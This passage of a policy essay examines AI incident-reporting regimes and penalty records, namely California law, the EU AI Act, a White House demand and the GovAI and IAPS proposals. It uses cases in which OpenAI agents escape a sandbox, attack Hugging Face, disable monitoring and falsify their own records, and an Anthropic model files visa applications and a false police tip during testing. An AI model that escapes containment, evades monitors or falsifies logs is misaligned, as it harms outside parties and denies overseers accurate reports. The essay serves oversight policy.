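This enforcement case has already produced information that the reporting law did not. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If those events, like the attack, were all below the reporting threshold, no critical safety incident report would have included that number.

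But the complaint also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. A company that expects to be a defendant has good reason to hand over as little as possible. If the case settles, as most securities cases do, a judge may never decide whether OpenAI ignored warnings. The sanction record would then contain the settlement amount and perhaps some promises about future tests, but no account of how the agents escaped that had been tested in court.

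### Incident reports and fines under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires both kinds of record. Under Article 73, providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, must report serious incidents to national authorities. The deadline is normally 15 days, but it is 10 days for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Serious incidents also include serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Nobody has to prove fault, but harm must have happened, so the article doesn't cover near misses.

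Article 55 separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice sets more precise deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model.

Article 99(11) requires each member state to tell the European Commission every year which fines it has issued under Article 99 and to describe any related court cases. But the Commission itself fines the developers of general-purpose models, under Article 101. If it fined OpenAI for failing to report an incident, the fine would not belong in any member state's yearly report. Anyone relying on those reports would miss the penalties most relevant to frontier AI.

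Some of these duties have little practical effect yet. Amendments in 2026 postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, Article 73 has little to apply to. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine their developers on 2 August 2026, a few weeks after the attack. Member states' yearly reports are also due already, but member states have fewer duties to enforce until the high-risk rules take effect.

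OpenAI notified EU authorities about the attack, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy paper from the research organisation GovAI. It is uncertain whether the Act required this. The attack may not have caused serious harm as the Act defines it. The Act's reporting duties also mainly concern models that a company has put on the European market, and one of the two models was an internal prototype.

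There seems to be no public account of what the authorities did with the notice. GovAI points out that EU rules don't require an independent investigation or require developers to routinely share what they learn. The notice could therefore have met every legal requirement without helping another company prevent a similar escape.

### Twenty visa applications

A less serious case shows how much these rules leave out. On 8 October 2026, Anthropic told the US State Department that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. A department official said the department had processed none of them and nobody had hacked its systems (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). Philadelphia police also said they had received a false homicide tip from one of Anthropic's models.

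The next day, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described several kinds of behaviour, including submitting sensitive forms on real websites and getting around restrictions on data. It called the real-world impact "minimal" and rated the behaviour much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents the company had disclosed earlier. Anthropic did not name the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

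| Rule or record | Attack on Hugging Face | Visa applications |
|---|---|---|
| State definition of a critical safety incident | Not reportable, according to California | Almost certainly not reportable |
| EU duty for general-purpose models | OpenAI notified the authorities | Probably not reportable |
| White House demand of October 2026 | Covered | Covered |
| GovAI's proposed rule on near misses | Covered | Probably covered |
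| Record of penalties | No entry | No entry |

The applications are still worth recording. A model that fills in a real form during a test has failed to keep the test separate from the real world, and the resulting harm depends largely on the form. An official has to read a visa application before acting on it, but a false homicide tip might send detectives to someone's door. Engineers could fix this failure after 20 harmless applications instead of waiting for a harmful one.

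The State Department had the applications all along, but nothing in the reports of the case suggests that it knew they came from an AI model. Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September, so the May application went unnoticed for about four months. Regular searches of test logs might have shortened that delay. A rule requiring immediate reports would not have, because Anthropic could not have reported the incidents before finding them.

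Anthropic's account and the official's were also more useful together than separately. The company described the behaviour without naming the department, while the official said how many applications there were and what had happened to them. A confidential report to a regulator could have included both from the start.

### Wider reporting rules

The White House responded to Anthropic's disclosure by demanding that all frontier AI companies immediately report incidents involving their models and repair the harm. Its Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior federal officials, called this "not optional". But Curi and colleagues note that the statement did not specify how the government would enforce the demand or penalise a company that ignored it. The statement also did not define an incident, so a cautious company might report every odd test result while another might report only break-ins,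 and both could say they had complied.

Earlier federal policy relied on voluntary cooperation, and the industry also had its own voluntary arrangements. The Future of Life Institute (2025) describes an agreement among developers including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. It found that the details of how companies used the agreement were unclear. Such sharing may help engineers at rival companies fix the same weakness, but outsiders can't tell whether the companies do it.

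A proper federal rule could also change incident reporting in California. State law lets the Office of Emergency Services designate federal incident-reporting rules or guidance that are equivalent to or stricter than the state's, according to the California Legislature. The White House statement is probably too vague to qualify, since it has no definition or deadline to compare with those in the state law.

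GovAI's proposals are more specific, and several address problems that the Hugging Face attack exposed. GovAI would include near misses and anything that models do during training, testing and internal use. It would require an independent investigation of sufficiently serious events, so that the developer could not choose the investigators' questions. It also wants more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer. For five days in July, Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it, but the public did not know whose agent it was.

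GovAI's plan would also require developers to preserve specified data. This is more important for AI agents than for most machines, because agents can falsify their own records, as OpenAI's agents did with some of theirs. Developers would also have to plan how to fix each failure, and someone would check that they had done it. Hospitals and the FAA both collected warnings that they did not act on, so requiring and checking fixes may be one of GovAI's most useful recommendations.

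Arnold and Llerena would base the threshold on how much people are likely to learn from a report. Reportable events would include surprising events, signs of advanced ability in dangerous fields such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security. Their threshold would have covered the attack without anyone having to decide whether the agents were deceptive. But it is vaguer than a list of harms, and a company could honestly believe that it had learned nothing new from an event. They propose giving an agency the power to write and update detailed rules, partly because a surprising event may become routine within a year.

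They also want agencies to be able to investigate. Nobody writing a form can anticipate every useful question about a new kind of failure. After the attack, outside experts wanted to know how strong the sandbox had been, what instructions the models had received, how their safeguards differed from those in public models, and how long OpenAI had taken to notice and stop them. The answers would change the lessons drawn from the attack. For example, an escape from a weak sandbox mainly calls for better security, while an escape from a strong one suggests that similar tests elsewhere may be unsafe.

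California's November 2026 recommendations go well beyond reporting. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced plans to expand incident reporting, set state safety standards and require independent testing during training, development and use. Under these plans, the state could also order a company to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency, and limit AI that designs its own successors. These are recommendations, so the existing threshold still applies until lawmakers or regulators change it.

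Independent testing would reduce the state's dependence on what companies choose to report. The shutdown power might be necessary if a model were still attacking other systems, but a developer that feared losing its best model would have a strong reason to describe an incident as minor. Pilots reported more freely when their reports went to NASA, which could not punish them. California could similarly have one office receive and study reports and another decide on shutdowns. The first office would pass on only the reports that suggest continuing danger.

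### Volume, lawsuits and secrets

Wider rules could produce far more reports than any agency could read. In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were examining tens of thousands of incidents in which frontier models had done something outside evaluators would consider a problem, according to Mills. Most were not known to have caused harm, and some came from tests in which researchers deliberately tried to make a model misbehave. Companies run hundreds of thousands of tests or more. If a model misbehaved in 2% of 500,000 runs, its developer would have 10,000 events to report.

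But an agency doesn't need a separate report on each incident. It could require prompt notice when a model affects someone outside the company, and a periodic summary of everything else. The SEC already does something similar with minor computer faults at stock exchanges. Arnold and Llerena also favour periodic reporting, and suggest a short first notice with details later if a full report would distract staff from containing the problem. An agency could feasibly investigate the 80 or so losses of control that OpenAI reportedly admitted to.

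Summaries could be better evidence than individual reports, because developers know how many tests they have run and can report how often incidents occur. Anthropic published such a rate for its Opus 5.5 model, which tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs in an experiment where it could not complete the task without escaping. Rates can be compared over time only if the tests are equally tempting, so a summary would need to describe the tests. Otherwise a company could improve its figures by giving its models less tempting tests.

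Companies also worry that their reports will be used as evidence against them, and the California lawsuit gives them reason to. Boone notes that Bonta cited OpenAI's own disclosure that agents inside the company could suppress and disable monitoring. Another developer might conclude that OpenAI would have been safer publishing nothing.

Existing penalties may be too small to outweigh that fear. California's law allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. By the same reasoning as for driverless cars, if a hidden failure has a 50% chance of exposure, a $1 million penalty makes reporting cheaper than hiding only when reporting costs the company less than $1 million. Even with a 90% chance of exposure, the limit is $9 million. A delayed model launch could cost a frontier developer much more.

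One answer is to reduce the legal risk of reporting. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a proposal from the AI policy institute IAPS, recommends safe harbours, which would protect companies from legal liability for taking part in a reporting scheme. GovAI suggests trying safe harbours in a pilot. IAPS also describes a kind of bond for voluntary schemes, in which developers pay in advance and gradually get the money back if they take part in good faith. This would reward reporting even when nobody else could discover the failure, though someone would still have to judge whether developers had acted in good faith.

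A safe harbour shouldn't cover risks that managers knew about and didn't correct. The state alleges, for example, that OpenAI missed or ignored signs of escaping agents for weeks before the attack. For other failures, authorities could investigate freely but not use the report itself as evidence, which is the FAA's rule for pilots' reports.

The wording of a reporting duty can create another bad incentive. If a company must report only what its risk assessments reveal, and no rule requires those assessments to be thorough, it can avoid reporting problems by looking less carefully. Arnold and Llerena would set minimum requirements for assessments and let companies combine and anonymise some findings. Anonymous reports would work better for routine findings than for a break-in.

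Secrecy is also a reasonable concern, because a detailed report could reveal how a company trains its models or how an attacker could copy what an agent did. That is a reason to keep parts of a report confidential. An agency could receive the full account, give technical details to companies with the same weakness, and publish a shorter description of what failed. After the attack, OpenAI reported the flaw its models had exploited to the software's maker, so that it could be fixed without anyone publishing instructions for exploiting it.

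Too much confidentiality would defeat the purpose of reporting. Outside experts, including employees of rival companies, worked out many of the important questions about the attack because OpenAI and Hugging Face had published some facts. Arnold and Llerena also criticise state laws that restrict officials from sharing companies' assessments of models used internally. A state agency might learn that an unreleased model could attack important computer systems, but lack the expertise to judge the danger and be legally barred from telling federal officials who have that expertise.
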